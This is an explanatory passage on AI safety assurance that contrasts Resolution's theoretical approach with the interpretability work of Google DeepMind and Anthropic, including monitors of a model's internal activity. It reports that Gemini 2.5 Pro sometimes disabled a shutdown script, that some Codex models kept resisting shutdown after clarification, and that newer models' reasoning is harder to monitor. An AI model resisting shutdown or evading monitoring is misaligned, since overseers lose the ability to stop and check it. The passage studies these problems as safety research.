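Resolution, a nonprofit that several singular learning theory researchers helped to found, seeks principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in controlled settings will carry over to long real-world tasks. Its founders describe most of the AI companies' approaches as reactive, meaning that they may work but give no principled insight into whether or when they will fail. They argue that a very complete theory of deep learning would let developers rule out some outcomes from the training data and the optimisation process alone. In the argument from absence, such a theory could address the possibility of substitutes, which no number of experiments can exclude entirely.

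They also seek asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method approaches a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour as quantities such as training time and data grow. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution aims to prove guarantees under assumptions about training and then bring real practice as close to those assumptions as possible, rather than prove guarantees for neural networks.

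Such a guarantee would change the safety case but not complete it. Instead of estimating the chance of an unknown substitute from a few dozen runs, the developer would have to show that the theorem's assumptions held in the real run. A departure from those assumptions would be a defeater. A guarantee that holds "as the quantities grow" is also weaker than one about the amount of data in an actual run, for the same reason that the free energy formula may be inaccurate at a particular number of examples. Resolution's founders accept much of this. They expect their theories to be simplified, and say that an experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof.

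Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution says it will use the money either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why it is hard. Such evidence could also be useful to assurance, because showing that a certain kind of training cannot exclude a hazard would stop developers from relying on an argument that assumes it can.

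### Confidence from practical use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to explain almost completely how networks compute their outputs, but by late 2025 this was no longer its main aim. In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to the interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

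Google DeepMind lists several technical obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave much of a model's activity unexplained, and backup components make ablation results hard to interpret. Models also now use long chains of reasoning and tool calls, so explaining how a model computes one token explains little of what it does.

The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to be more reliable on unfamiliar data because their features were interpretable. Tests mostly showed otherwise, and the team gave such work a lower priority. It also recommends trying simple methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read its written reasoning and found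 that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutdown took precedence, it always complied.

This was a good result for that model, but it would support only a narrow claim in a safety case. The team notes that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. The explanation also relied on the model's written reasoning. However, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

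Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now also focuses on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. In an assurance case, such a monitor would mainly support the detection premise and catch errors during use. It would not rule out other mechanisms.

### How the two sides answer each other

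Critics of the practical approach say it leads researchers to abandon the most important questions. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from many limited improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI even if none solves alignment.

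Google DeepMind concedes that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It thinks the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it, and that work with no way to measure progress can continue for months without finding anything. It would still welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory if the method verifiably worked on an important task.

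Resolution answers that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. It plans to combine theory with experiments, using each to screen out false progress in the other. It also says that independence will make it easier to speak publicly if it finds only obstacles. Its founders recognise that they too could be drawn into urgent practical work.

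The disagreement is partly about time. If developers will deploy dangerous systems within two or three years, a monitor with a measured miss rate may be worth more than a theory that arrives too late. But even with such a monitor, the case that a capability is absent cannot be much stronger than the necessity premise allows. In the worked example, a perfect monitor would still leave a 10 per cent chance that the capability is present. Practical researchers can reduce that figure with blocked runs and behavioural tests, without waiting for a theory. They cannot test substitutes that appear only in models larger than any they can afford to train repeatedly. For those, a developer needs a general reason to extrapolate, such as a theorem or a regularity that has held at every smaller scale.
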